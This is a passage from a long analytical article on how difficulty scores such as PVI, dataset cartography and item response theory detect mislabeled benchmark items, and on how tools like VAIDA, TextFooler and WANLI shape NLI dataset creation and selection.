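| 95% | 47.5 | 47.5 | 50% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% |

The table leaves out the few cases where the model is wrong about a mislabeled example. As a model improves, its apparent errors become a worse measure of real difficulty. A wrong-label rate of 5% is not extreme, since SNLI's extra annotators overruled the writer's label slightly more often than that.

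The calculation assumes that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the wrong labels. But people mislabel some examples more often than others, for instance by mistaking a car for a truck, and a model can learn a consistent mistake from its training data. If the 95% model reproduced half of the 50 wrong labels, only 25 of its apparent errors, about a third, would come from wrong labels.

#### Agreement between the scores

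Close agreement between two difficulty scores is weak evidence that either is valid. Ethayarajh and colleagues report that PVI closely follows cartography's confidence on SNLI. But with three equally common labels, PVI is log₂(3p), where p is the probability the model gives the recorded label, and confidence is an average of the same kind of probability over several epochs. The two scores should therefore agree, and a wrong label lowers both.

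Confidence and PVI differ mainly in how they treat extreme cases. If p, the probability the model gives to the example's label, falls from 1% to 0.1%, confidence hardly changes, while PVI drops by 3.3 bits. PVI is therefore better at ranking the worst examples, but a few confident predictions of a different label can dominate its average.

### Finding faulty questions in current benchmarks

Because wrong labels strongly affect difficulty scores, researchers now use the scores to look for such labels. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks test knowledge or mathematics, and others test whether a model can pick the best of several responses.

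For each question, Land and Bikel fitted two curves. In one, the chance of matching the recorded answer approaches 100% as ability rises, and in the other it approaches zero. They flagged the question if the second curve fit better. In one flagged question, the response recorded as better was a text on Japanese business etiquette that said women are expected to lead meetings.

They flagged 874 questions, and 81% of these were mislabeled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. Since about 18,300 questions were unflagged, the method probably found a little over half of the faulty ones. Excluding questions without a clear best answer, 95% of the 200 most suspicious were mislabeled. GPT-5.4, a language model, made most of these judgments by combining those of several strong models. It may make the same mistakes as they do, although removing it from the 114 models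 barely changed the ranking.

Counting how many of the ten best models disagreed with the recorded answer is much simpler and did nearly as well, with 91.5% compared to 95%. Using the lowest discrimination values from a plain two-parameter model gave only 72.5%.

All these methods can fail when strong models make the same mistake. If weak models guess at random and strong ones choose the same plausible wrong option, the results look just like those for a mislabeled question. Land and Bikel therefore recommend that people review the flagged questions before changing any labels.

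The suspected wrong labels also revealed a possible problem with one reward model, a type of model that rates responses during training. Its ratings matched those labels 78% of the time on the preference benchmarks, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have included the benchmarks' labels, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to them.

#### Physics questions

The base-rate problem is severe on benchmarks that strong models have nearly solved. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review apparent errors on six physics benchmarks, including the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions from experts. The physicists examined 98 physics questions from this exam that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. They attributed 86 failures to faulty questions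 or reference answers, four to the grading and only eight to the model.

The physicists removed the 86 faulty questions from the original 202, leaving 116, and the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing any 86 questions that the model always fails would raise its score to about 82%, whether or not they were faulty. The physicists also didn't check the questions that the model had sometimes answered "correctly", so some faulty ones may remain.

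The results on CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 condensed matter problems, are more convincing. The reviewers repaired 29 problems, removed only one and kept the same grading method, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

Grading errors can also make an example look hard. On another of the benchmarks, the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), while the reference answer was √6P/18. These are equal, but the automatic grader gave no credit.

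*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with a stronger model. It tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physics. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to fail several. When the experts who wrote the problems rechecked them, they found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in each such case the model's answer was right. GPT-6 Astra's final score, with internet access, was 49 out of 50.

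No model solved the remaining problem, which asks for a differential equation that produces a given curve. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that its solution involves "some play on the terms in the prompt". Any score based on model errors would rank it hardest of the 50, but some of that difficulty comes from the wording.

Item response theory would probably not have revealed the wrong solutions in *TheoPhysEval*. On a multiple-choice test, weak models sometimes choose a wrong reference answer by chance, while strong models avoid it, which gives the question negative discrimination. But models almost never match a wrong numerical answer by chance, so every model would fail the question and it would look extremely difficult. Land and Bikel therefore separately examined the questions that every model had failed, since unanimous disagreement with the reference answer is a sign that it is wrong.

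### When the reference model changes

The Data Quality Index was designed to avoid scores that depend on a particular model. Difficulty scores always depend on one, but some are more stable than others.

Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on WinoGrande from five random starting points. Correlations between runs averaged at least 0.75 for both confidence and variability. With a different model, the overall pattern stayed similar, but individual examples could move to another region, and weaker models separated the regions less clearly.

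Ethayarajh and colleagues compared PVI scores from four models and found correlations above 0.80 on SNLI, but only 0.40 to 0.65 on CoLA, a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They attribute the lower correlations to the models' difficulty with CoLA, which makes the scores noisier. All four models were small and similar in design, so a much stronger model might rank the examples quite differently, even on SNLI.

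PVI also depends on how long the model is trained. For BERT on SNLI, PVI after one epoch had a correlation of 0.76 with PVI after ten. By the tenth epoch, average PVI had dropped noticeably although accuracy had barely changed, because the model was giving less probability to the right labels. Cartography has a related weakness, since it scores examples that the model is training on. A large model can eventually memorize a wrong label, which would raise its confidence in that label and make the example look ambiguous instead of hard.

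A better model affects correctly and wrongly labeled examples in opposite ways:

| Score | Hard example with a correct label | Example with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Rises towards 1 | Stays low or falls, unless the model memorizes the label |
| PVI | Rises towards its maximum, 1.58 bits on SNLI | Falls further below zero |
| Item response theory, with better models added | Its difficulty becomes easier to estimate | Its discrimination is more likely to be negative |

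With a model that has learned that ping pong is table tennis, that example would rise from the bottom of the PVI ranking to near the top, but the laughing woman example would stay at the bottom. As models improve, the lowest-scoring examples are therefore more likely to be mislabeled and less likely to be subtle.

Item response theory depends less on any one model and more on the whole group of models tested. For the 100 questions it ranked most suspicious, Land and Bikel's method had a precision of 98% with all 114 models, 90% with 29 and 71% with seven. Even 114 models provide less evidence than 114 independent models would, because many learned from similar data and make similar mistakes.

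The difficulty scale also depends on the group. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, so a difficulty of 1.2 from one group of models can't be compared directly with 1.2 from another. Hofmann and colleagues point out that questions no model in the group has solved all get practically the same maximum difficulty. Ranking them requires answers from a model that can solve at least some of them, and the estimates have to be updated as such models appear.

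## Using scores to guide the people who write examples

Dataset makers get most difficulty scores only after the writers have finished. VAIDA scores each draft while its writer is still working on it and offers to help improve it. The main questions are whether writers then produce better examples or only examples with better scores, and whether the recorded labels stay correct.

### One example, from draft to decision

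In one of the twelve test cases from the first DQI paper, the writer sees the caption "The dog is catching a treat" and has to supply one hypothesis per label. The screen also shows the original SNLI instructions with their sample answers. For the contradiction, the writer enters "The cat is not catching a treat" and clicks a review button.

The index's colored circles then appear, along with the draft's overall quality score and estimated chance of acceptance. Hovering over a circle brings up an explanation and highlights the words responsible. Under the color boundaries Mishra and colleagues published in 2020, this draft gets a red circle for word overlap because it repeats "catching" and "treat" from the caption.

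The writer can now submit the draft, revise it by hand or use AutoFix. AutoFix hides each word of the hypothesis in turn, measures how much a model's output changes, and replaces the most influential word. It replaces one word at a time so the writer can see how each change affects the score, and it stops once the quality is at least moderate. Mishra and colleagues call it a model-independent version of an earlier method, although ranking the words this way requires a model.

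For four of the test cases, Arunkumar and colleagues list the hypothesis before and after AutoFix's suggestions, with the score of the component for premise-hypothesis similarity:

| Original hypothesis | Revised hypothesis | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman is preparing to sleep on a treadmill | A woman is organizing to rest on a treadmill | 2.47 | 2.53 |
| The cat is not catching a treat | The cat is not getting a treat | 2.75 | 3.69 |
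| Three young men watching a tennis match […] because their brother is playing | Three youthful men observing a tennis match […] because their brother is performing | 2.64 | 2.68 |
| A man smiles | A person is grinning | 3.24 | 6.30 |

The treat example's score rises by about a third, but the revised sentence still contains "cat" and "not", the two words that suggest a contradiction. The tennis example keeps its added reason, a common sign of a neutral hypothesis. In the last row, the score almost doubles, but the revision changes "man" to "person", the kind of generalization that SNLI's writers used for entailments. These results are expected because the component gives higher scores to wording that differs from the premise and doesn't use the label.

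After writers submit their examples, a reviewer works through them in batches of 50. The reviewer can accept an example after looking only at its colors and percentile, or open a separate screen for each component. One screen shows the similarity between every pair of words in the example. The writer then sees the decision, a history of their scores, and their ranking against other writers. Writers can also look at each other's past examples, which may help beginners but could also lead writers to copy a successful formula.

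If an example is promising but scores too low, the reviewer can send it to TextFooler, an existing program for attacking language models. TextFooler finds the words that matter most to a model's answer and replaces them with similar words until the answer changes. VAIDA keeps the original label, assuming that synonyms don't change the meaning. In the 2020 design, writers earned less for examples repaired this way.

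This assumption is risky because a replacement that changes the meaning may also change the correct answer. When it does, a good model will change its answer too, and TextFooler counts that as a successful attack. The better a model is at interpreting the sentences, the larger the share of its answer changes that will come from real changes in meaning.

### Retraining on altered examples

Mishra and colleagues tested TextFooler by training models on SNLI data that included different numbers of altered examples. They measured percentage accuracy on four datasets: an ordinary test set, a stress test of known weaknesses in NLI models, Adversarial NLI (ANLI), and a set that included altered examples.

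| Model | Altered training examples | Test set | Stress test | ANLI | Test with altered examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0 | 51.8 | 51.3 | 32.2 | 44.2 |
| BERT | 41,753 | 52.2 | 51.9 | 31.8 | 70.3 |
| BERT | 162,766 | 51.3 | 52.3 | 32.0 | 72.3 |
| BERT | 204,787 | 49.3 | 53.6 | 31.2 | 73.5 |
| BERT | 289,160 | 50.8 | 53.3 | 31.3 | 75.1 |
| RoBERTa | 0 | 59.1 | 74.5 | 33.9 | 59.6 |
| RoBERTa | 41,753 | 58.6 | 73.7 | 33.6 | 52.4 |

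The paper's abstract says models trained on the "renovated" SNLI generalize better to other data. The table gives this claim little support. With 289,160 altered examples, BERT gained 2.0 points on the stress test but lost 0.9 on ANLI. RoBERTa, the stronger model, did worse on all four tests.

The stress test has 59,199 examples, so a gain of two points is too large to be explained by the choice of test examples. But the table gives only one result per setting, and retraining the same model can also shift such scores. There is also no comparison with a model given the same number of additional unaltered examples. The losses on ANLI mean little because neither model did noticeably better, before or after the change, than the roughly one-third accuracy expected from guessing among three labels.

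BERT's largest gain, from 44.2% to 75.1%, came on the test that included TextFooler's alterations. This mostly indicates that BERT learned to handle the kind of change it had trained on. If some altered examples had wrong labels in both training and testing, learning to reproduce those labels would also have raised the score.

Mishra and colleagues did not expect RoBERTa's losses and looked for the cause. They found that TextFooler had changed the correct label "in many cases", though they don't say how many. For a premise describing a man, a woman and a child on a beach, TextFooler changed the hypothesis "A family of three is at a beach" to "A family of four is at a beach", which turns an entailment into a contradiction. In another example, a boy jumps on a skateboard in the middle of a bridge, and TextFooler changed "sidewalk" to "pavement" in the hypothesis. Mishra and colleagues judged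 that the boy could not be on the sidewalk but might be on the pavement, so the contradiction became neutral.

Such wrong labels could explain why RoBERTa got worse, but nobody corrected them and retrained the model. The experiment mainly tests TextFooler and does not measure whether people who see the index's colors write examples that make better training data.

Mishra and colleagues also used AutoFix to build a series of three test sets. They altered examples, kept only those that models got wrong, narrowed the green range of the most sensitive components by 20%, and repeated the process. Each set was harder than the one before. This procedure has a similar weakness. If a replacement makes the recorded label wrong, a model's correct answer counts as an error, so the example stays in the set.

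### A study with 31 participants

In the 2023 paper, Arunkumar and colleagues recruited software developers, testing managers and students. Twenty-three participants wrote examples and eight reviewed them, each using several versions of the interface. Writers worked without feedback, with colors only, with AutoFix only, and with the full system. Reviewers worked without help, with colors, with the detailed charts, with TextFooler, and with everything. The system already held 100 high-scoring SNLI examples, and writers had to produce at least three examples per version.

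Participants then rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and performance. These are the writers' results compared with working without feedback:

| Version | Time allowed | Effort | Examples written | Overall rating of the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colors only | 10 minutes | +60% | −8.3% | +27.3% |
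| AutoFix only | 10 minutes | +5% | +25% | +13.6% |
| Full system | 15 minutes | −20% | +83.3% | +54.5% |

Showing writers only the colors made the task harder because they had to correct drafts they would otherwise have submitted. AutoFix alone raised frustration by 88.8% because writers didn't trust its suggestions when they couldn't see how the suggestions affected the score. Together, the two tools reduced frustration by 44.4% and mental demand by 38.1%. It seems plausible that the colors make AutoFix easier to trust and that AutoFix makes a red circle easier to deal with.

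However, writers had 15 minutes with the full system and only 10 without feedback, so the 83% increase in examples was only about 22% per minute. They wrote slightly more examples per minute with AutoFix alone than with the full system. The extra time may also have contributed to the 29.1% drop in time pressure.

The order of the versions also matters, because people get better with practice. Arunkumar and colleagues write that the order was random. But *Real-Time Visual Feedback for Educative Benchmark Creation*, an earlier preprint by Arunkumar, Mishra and colleagues, describes a study, also with 23 writers and eight reviewers, in which everyone used the versions in the same order, with the full system last. Several results in the two papers match to the first decimal place, including the 38.1% drop in mental demand, so the papers may share data. If the order was fixed, some of the full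 system's advantage probably came from practice.

The abstract of the 2023 paper also reports that the system increased performance by 34.6% for writers and 30.8% for reviewers. These figures come from a questionnaire that asked participants how well they thought they did. Someone who sees green circles has an obvious reason to feel successful, and one writer said, "when there's green, I know I've done it right".

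### What the fall in artifacts means

Arunkumar and colleagues report that the level of artifacts in the new examples fell by 45.8% across the versions, and by 71.7% when reviewers also applied TextFooler. They measured artifacts with the Data Quality Index, the score the writers had seen and tried to improve. The fall is therefore good evidence that people can raise the score when they see it, but much weaker evidence that the examples contain fewer clues to their labels.

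In the treat example, replacing "catching" with "getting" raises the score but leaves both clues in place. A better outcome measure would be one the writers were not trying to improve, such as the accuracy of a hypothesis-only classifier trained on ordinary SNLI. One reviewer expected the system to make such a classifier less accurate, but Arunkumar and colleagues do not report testing this.

It is also unclear how well the colors identify artifacts. In the preprint, they agreed with AFLite less often on other datasets than on the twelve SNLI cases. They agreed in 7 of 12 cases for MultiNLI and in 5 of 8 each for SQuAD 2.0 and Story Cloze. Even these figures count yellow as correct whether AFLite retained or removed the example.

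### Harder examples or wrong labels?

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested three models on the 345 new examples, 69 for each of five conditions. BERT and RoBERTa were trained on the full SNLI dataset, while GPT-3 was given only a few examples in its prompt. Accuracy fell by 31.3% for BERT, 22.5% for RoBERTa and 14.98% for GPT-3.

The abstract attributes these drops to examples created in the study, but they come only from the condition in which a reviewer had altered the examples with TextFooler. Because TextFooler is designed to make models fail, the drops are weak evidence of what the writers had learned. The condition with colors alone is more informative, with accuracy 20.66% lower for BERT and 12.89% lower for GPT-3 than on examples written without feedback.

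These samples are small. With 69 examples, each one counts for 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, and an accuracy of 80% has a margin of error of about nine points. The drop for BERT is probably too large to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

Neither the paper nor its appendix reports an independent check of the labels. Examples from the first four conditions went into the test without any changes by a reviewer, so the reviewers did not serve as a check either. Writers who try to satisfy seven scores at once, or accept a suggested word to turn a circle green, could easily produce a sentence that no longer fits its label.

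Even a moderate number of wrong labels would substantially lower measured accuracy. Suppose a model gives the truly correct answer for 90% of examples, and feedback makes the examples no harder but raises the share of wrong labels from 5% to 25%. The model's measured accuracy would fall from about 86% to 68%. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened in the study, because harder examples and wrong labels can both lower measured accuracy in the same way.

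The TextFooler condition is somewhat suspect. The 2020 paper had already found that the program's rewrites can change which label is correct. The 2023 appendix lists three of its rewrites, and at least one has this problem. The premise describes a woman enjoying the breeze of a fan. The original hypothesis, "The woman has a fan", became "The woman owns a fan". The recorded label is still entailment, although the fan may belong to someone else. The example's score rose from 2.13 to 2.73.

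Wrong labels probably don't fully explain the drops, because they should hurt an accurate model at least as much as an inaccurate one, and the drops were smaller for the larger models. Arunkumar and colleagues take this as a sign that larger models are more robust. It could also be because TextFooler tailors its replacements to one model, and these often work less well on another. Asking five people to relabel the 345 examples would have cost little and helped show how much of the drops came from wrong labels.

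### What VAIDA's designers still wanted to test

Arunkumar and colleagues have not tried VAIDA on a real crowdsourcing platform because, they say, it was too expensive for the paper. They don't know whether paid workers would stay with the task, or how the interface compares with training workers thoroughly beforehand. A large project would also need enough reviewers to make timely decisions. The charts become crowded as a dataset grows, so reviewers would see only the 200 to 300 examples with the most similar artifact levels.

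Learning to use the system also takes time. In a smaller follow-up with seven writers and two reviewers, writers relied less on AutoFix after about 50 examples, and reviewers used TextFooler more efficiently after about 75. Both took about a quarter more examples when the dataset already held 500. Arunkumar and colleagues think this is partly because each new example affects a larger dataset's score less. The main study required only three examples per version, so most of its results probably describe beginners.

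Some benefits seem likely to hold up anyway. Participants clearly preferred the full system, and they learned from it. When asked at the end what high quality meant, they mentioned keeping hypotheses about equally long for all labels, spreading modifiers and phrases like "not bad" across the labels, and repeating fewer words from the premise. These answers match what earlier research found in SNLI. Participants also did not submit slightly changed copies of their earlier examples.

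An interface that gives such advice within seconds could be useful even if its current scores are poor. VAIDA's design allows other metrics to replace the index. One candidate is the p(label | word) of each word in a draft, which would have flagged "cat" and "not" in the treat example.

### Starting with the instructions

In *Don't Blame the Annotator* (2022), Parmar, Mishra and colleagues argue that bad habits begin in the instructions that dataset creators write, whereas guiding writers with scores assumes that they begin with the writers. SNLI's sample answers may be one source of such habits. Some other projects have tried to avoid the problem by giving writers as little as possible to imitate.

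Arunkumar and colleagues cite this work as a reason for continuous feedback, since writers produce biased examples even when they have instructions. But if the instructions are a source of the bias, they should be changed too. The VAIDA study kept the SNLI sample answers in its interface, so its feedback may have been correcting habits that those answers encouraged. A comparison with a group that saw more varied sample answers would have shown how much this simpler remedy helps.

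### Asking linguists to watch the data

*Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (Parrish, Huang and colleagues, 2021) tested feedback that adapts to the data but is chosen by people. The researchers divided crowdworkers into three groups, who wrote NLI examples in five weekly rounds. One group worked in the usual way. After each round, linguists examined the second group's examples and set new constraints. The third group received similar guidance and could also talk to the linguists in a chatroom.

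In each round, the linguists used PMI to choose five to seven new words that writers could no longer use under a particular label. They also offered optional challenges for a bonus of five to ten cents, such as writing a hypothesis that shares no content words with the premise. Writers attempted a challenge in 28.6% of examples in the second group and 21.2% in the third.

Each group checked 500 of its examples per round. Four people labeled each one, and the final label was the majority vote of those four and the writer. The accuracy below is for a RoBERTa model trained on MultiNLI and tested on all the checked examples up to that round. The cost includes the linguists' time at $40 an hour.

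| Group | Accuracy after round 1 | Accuracy after round 5 | Examples that passed the check | Cost per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual method | 84% | 87% | 93.7% | $0.38 |
| Linguists | 82% | 82% | 89.8% | $0.50 |
| Linguists and chatroom | 86% | 84% | 91.4% | $0.60 |

After five rounds, the second group's examples were five points harder for the model than those written in the usual way. They were already two points harder after the first round, before the linguists had imposed any constraints. The third group's examples started out two points easier than the usual ones and ended up three points harder. The constraints therefore seem to have made the examples harder by roughly three to five points. Wrong labels are less likely to explain this difference than in VAIDA's study, because several people had checked every test example.

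A hypothesis-only model also did worse on the examples from both groups with linguists, and the gap grew over the rounds, though the evidence for this growth is borderline (p = 0.049). The writers never saw this model's results, but the linguists used them, along with PMI, to choose the constraints, so the measure is not completely independent. Unlike a fall in the index, though, it tests whether the hypothesis gives away the label.

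The benefits did not extend much beyond the problems the linguists had targeted. Models trained on the three datasets did about equally well on MultiNLI examples from other genres and on ANLI. Some scores improved on HANS, the test set where word overlap is misleading, but the gains were statistically significant only for a model that had already trained on MultiNLI. The chatroom brought no measurable benefit, although it took eight to ten more hours of the linguists' time each week.

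The list of forbidden words would be easy to automate because it needs only counts of words and labels. It resembles the feedback that VAIDA's label component should give writers, and it is much easier to understand than a red circle. But Parrish and colleagues introduced the list and the challenges together, so we can't tell from their results how well the list would work alone.

### Expert feedback compared with other writers' opinions

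Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021), in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, ran a randomized trial with multiple-choice questions about short texts. They assigned crowdworkers to one of four procedures and collected about 1,500 questions from each:

- **Baseline:** workers simply wrote questions.
- **Justification:** they also explained what made each question difficult.
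- **Crowd:** they completed a tutorial and three practice rounds, with feedback mostly from other workers.
- **Expert:** the same, with feedback from researchers throughout.

Ten other people answered each of 500 questions from each procedure and could mark a question invalid. The first two columns below show accuracy on the questions where everyone agreed. The third shows the accuracy of a RoBERTa model that was given the text and answer options but not the question. Guessing would give 25%.

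| Procedure | People | RoBERTa | RoBERTa without the question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.1% | 92.1% | 69.9% | $1.75 |
| Justification | 98.7% | 93.2% | 57.9% | $2.00 |
| Crowd | 98.6% | 88.9% | 57.7% | $5.00 |
| Expert | 99.3% | 85.4% | 52.0% | $3.76 |

Expert feedback worked best. With it, the gap between people and RoBERTa was 13.9 points, compared with 7.0 for the baseline, and the gap was also largest for a second, stronger model. The expert group's questions were also the hardest to answer without reading them. However, accuracy from the answer options alone was about 35% in every group, so feedback did not reduce the clues within the options. Training on the harder questions did not produce clearly better models, perhaps because the datasets were small.

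This trial also shows why the label check matters. On all the questions with ten answers, including those where people disagreed, RoBERTa scored 6.6 points lower on the expert group's questions than on the baseline's. But people also scored 3.1 points lower, so some of the drop may have come from ambiguous questions or wrong labels. On the questions with unanimous answers, RoBERTa still scored 6.7 points lower, while people did equally well on both sets. This is much better evidence that the expert group's questions were harder for the model without being more ambiguous or more often mislabelled.

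Asking workers to justify their questions hardly helped. In a sample of 100 justifications, 48 were copies or near-copies of others, and most of those were empty phrases about needing good knowledge. Workers had no incentive to write better ones.

Feedback from other workers was less effective than expert feedback, and the resulting questions were almost no harder for the second model. This is probably because the workers' judgments were unreliable. Agreement was 0.33 among the workers and 0.65 among the experts, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In the crowd group, difficulty rose most after the first practice round, the only one for which experts gave the feedback.

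The trial cannot separate the effect of teaching from the effect of selection, because only the better writers advanced after each round, and 20% of those who completed the tutorial reached the final round. The feedback may have taught them to write harder questions, or the experts may have picked people who already could. The difference may not matter much to someone building a dataset, but it matters for VAIDA, which is meant to teach every writer without dismissing any.

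Expert assessment took about 30 minutes per worker, whereas VAIDA scores a draft within seconds. Automatic feedback could therefore be worthwhile even if it were only partly as effective. It is also perfectly consistent, but that doesn't help if the score measures the wrong thing, as it did when AutoFix improved the treat example.

A useful trial of VAIDA would randomly assign paid writers to see real colors, a list of forbidden words, or colors unrelated to their drafts. The last group would show how much of the benefit comes from making people reconsider what they wrote. Several people would then relabel the finished examples without seeing the scores, and a hypothesis-only model would test how well each group's labels could be predicted without the premise.

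## Using scores to choose which examples to keep

Dataset builders can also apply a score after the writers have finished, to decide which examples to keep. Whether this is a good idea depends on what the examples are for. A training set doesn't have to be representative, as long as it produces a model that does better on new data. But a test set has to rank models correctly, and an unrepresentative selection can rank a worse model above a better one.

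### Training data: difficulty and coverage

A model trained on the examples AFLite selected from SNLI did far better on the misleading examples in HANS than one trained on a random subset of the same size. *Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (2025) suggests a general reason for such gains. Easy examples tend to contain more shortcuts, such as negation words in contradictions, so favoring difficult ones should help on out-of-distribution tests. The paper does not test this expectation.

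The examples that are difficult for a model include many with wrong labels. If 5% of a dataset's labels are wrong, and all of them are in the most difficult quarter, training on that quarter alone raises the share of wrong labels to 20%. *BWS* (2024) reports an experiment with CIFAR-10, a collection of small labeled photographs, in which 20% of the labels were wrong. Methods that favor difficult images lost accuracy. The paper's own method, which searches for the best range of difficulty to train on, produced a more accurate model than training on all the data, including the wrong labels.

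*Automatic Pruning of Fine-tuning Datasets for Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports a similar result for text. On MultiNLI, SNLI and a dataset of film-review sentences, its selected subsets beat random ones in most cases, though the best subset size for one model did not carry over to another. The paper attributes the gains to leaving out hard-to-learn examples, whereas AFLite removes the easiest ones. Either approach can be right, because wrong labels are the bigger problem in some datasets and shortcuts are in others.

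Difficulty scores seem less useful for training today's language models. In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) tested five of them, including PVI and cartography's confidence and variability. They trained two language models on the most difficult examples from three multiple-choice datasets, keeping between 1% and 75% of each. Random selection was consistently competitive and often the best method. Training on half of the data usually matched training on all of it, so the datasets contained a lot of redundancy, but the difficulty scores did not reliably identify it.

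Pandia and colleagues suspected that difficult examples come from a narrow part of the dataset. To measure this, they grouped all examples into clusters by their embeddings and compared the share of each cluster in the full dataset, P, with its share in the selected subset, Q. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, where M is the average of P and Q:

JSD = ½ Σ P log(P / M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q / M)

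The divergence is zero if the subset has the same mix as the dataset. If half of a dataset is about cooking and half about law, and the selected examples are all about law, it is 0.31 bits. Random subsets always had the lowest divergence. Across methods and subset sizes, higher divergence went with lower accuracy, with rank correlations between −0.71 and −0.90.

These correlations probably overstate the importance of coverage. A larger subset automatically resembles the full dataset more closely and usually trains a better model. Because the calculation pools subsets containing 1% to 75% of the data, it would give a negative correlation even if coverage made no difference among subsets of the same size. Pandia and colleagues acknowledge they have not established causation.

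Their other experiment is a more direct test. They trained OLMo 2 7B on subsets of 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a mixture of many kinds of tasks, and built the subsets by taking one random example from each of many clusters. The table shows percentage scores on MMLU, the reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) and the programming tasks of HumanEval. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and gradient variance measures how much the model's sensitivity to the input changes during training.

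| Examples kept | MMLU, 1% kept | MMLU, 25% kept | BBH, 1% kept | BBH, 25% kept | HumanEval, 1% kept | HumanEval, 25% kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence | 61.7 | 62.1 | 45.2 | 48.0 | 15.7 | 29.5 |
| Highest variability | 61.6 | 61.9 | 7.5 | 47.9 | 14.9 | 30.6 |
| Highest perplexity | 61.6 | 61.7 | 11.5 | 48.3 | 6.5 | 31.4 |
| Highest gradient variance | 61.0 | 61.2 | 45.7 | 48.3 | 30.5 | 32.3 |
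| Random | 60.9 | 61.7 | 47.4 | 48.2 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Best coverage | 61.6 | 62.6 | 48.6 | 48.4 | 30.5 | 40.2 |

With all 50,000 examples, the model scored 62.2, 48.5 and 45.9 on the three benchmarks. The methods scored about the same on MMLU, but on the other two benchmarks, selecting by some difficulty scores gave very poor results when only 500 examples remained. Selecting for coverage did well overall, although random selection beat it by almost five points on HumanEval when 5% of the data remained. Choosing the example with the highest perplexity from each cluster was no better than choosing one at random, so difficulty added nothing useful once coverage was good.

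Selection also takes computing time. Calculating PVI, for example, requires training on the full dataset twice, so someone who wants to train on less data to save time would already have used the time they hoped to save.

### WANLI: new examples modeled on ambiguous ones

Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, used a score to decide which examples to imitate instead of which to keep. They built a new NLI dataset from MultiNLI as follows:

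1. Train RoBERTa on MultiNLI and take the quarter of examples with the highest variability, which cartography calls ambiguous.
2. For each chosen example, find the four most similar ones with the same label, judging by the trained model's embeddings. These often involve the same kind of reasoning about different topics.
3. Show all five to the language model GPT-3 and have it write five new examples of the same kind.
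4. Discard obvious failures, then keep the half on which RoBERTa's predictions varied most from epoch to epoch.
5. Have two crowdworkers label each example, with the option to revise or reject it.

In one MultiNLI example, the premise is that each part has a 5 percent chance of being free of defects, and the hypothesis is that each part has a 95 percent chance of having a defect. GPT-3 followed the same pattern with a premise that 1 percent of the seats were vacant and a hypothesis that 99 percent were occupied.

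The crowdworkers reviewed 118,724 examples, of which 107,885 were kept in the dataset. They revised only 3.5% of these. The low rate was partly deliberate, because workers who revised freely in pilot tests often brought back the familiar artifacts. When the two workers chose different labels, Liu and colleagues picked one at random, so some recorded labels are close to arbitrary.

RoBERTa was more accurate on all eight out-of-distribution tests when trained on WANLI than when trained on MultiNLI, which has almost four times as many examples.

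| Test | Number of labels | Trained on MultiNLI | Trained on WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-written diagnostics | 3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |
| Adversarial NLI | 3 | 32.4 | 41.1 |
| Fact checking (FEVER) | 3 | 68.3 | 70.1 |
| HANS | 2 | 78.1 | 89.3 |
| Question answering (QNLI) | 2 | 52.7 | 81.4 |
| Pronouns (Winograd NLI) | 2 | 56.1 | 67.3 |
| Search questions (NQ-NLI) | 2 | 62.3 | 64.2 |
| Four BIG-Bench tasks | 2 | 64.7 | 85.2 |

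These gains are hard to dismiss, because the tests come from many sources and MultiNLI is the larger dataset. Training on WANLI alone even beat training on both datasets combined on seven of the eight tests. However, the average gain was 14.7 points on the two-label tests and only 5.0 on the three-label tests. In the two-label tests, the model only has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, so part of the gain may come from a change in how readily it answers "entailment". WANLI's label mix is quite different from MultiNLI's, with only 15% contradictions.

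It is also unclear how much the ambiguity score contributed to the improvement, because the new text, the filter and the human review could each explain some of it. Liu and colleagues did not test the parts separately because each variant would have required collecting another large dataset. A version that started from randomly chosen MultiNLI examples would have been the most useful comparison.

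WANLI has fewer of the old artifacts but some new ones. When the labels were balanced and the datasets were the same size, a hypothesis-only classifier scored 41.6% on WANLI and 49.6% on MultiNLI. But a premise-only classifier scored 42.9% on WANLI, above the one-third expected from guessing. MultiNLI doesn't have this problem because each of its premises comes with a hypothesis for every label. Words such as "second" and "was" also became clues to the label in WANLI, for no obvious reason. A builder who checked only the hypotheses would have seen an improvement and missed the clues in the premises.

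Adversarially collected examples have a more mixed record as training data. Phang and colleagues summarize earlier research in which training on them improved models' performance on other adversarial datasets but worsened it on out-of-domain ones. Collecting the data over many rounds gave better results.

### Test data: filtering against one model

Filtering a test set can make two equally good models score differently. Suppose models A and B each answer 80% of 1,000 questions correctly, and their errors are independent. To make the test harder, its builder drops half of the 800 questions that A answers correctly. A gets 400 of the remaining 600 right, or 67%. The choice of questions doesn't depend on B's errors, so B still scores about 80%.

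Real models make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the effect. In the last column of this table, A and B are both wrong on 150 questions, and each is wrong on another 50 that the other gets right.

| Test set | Model A | Model B, independent errors | Model B, mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
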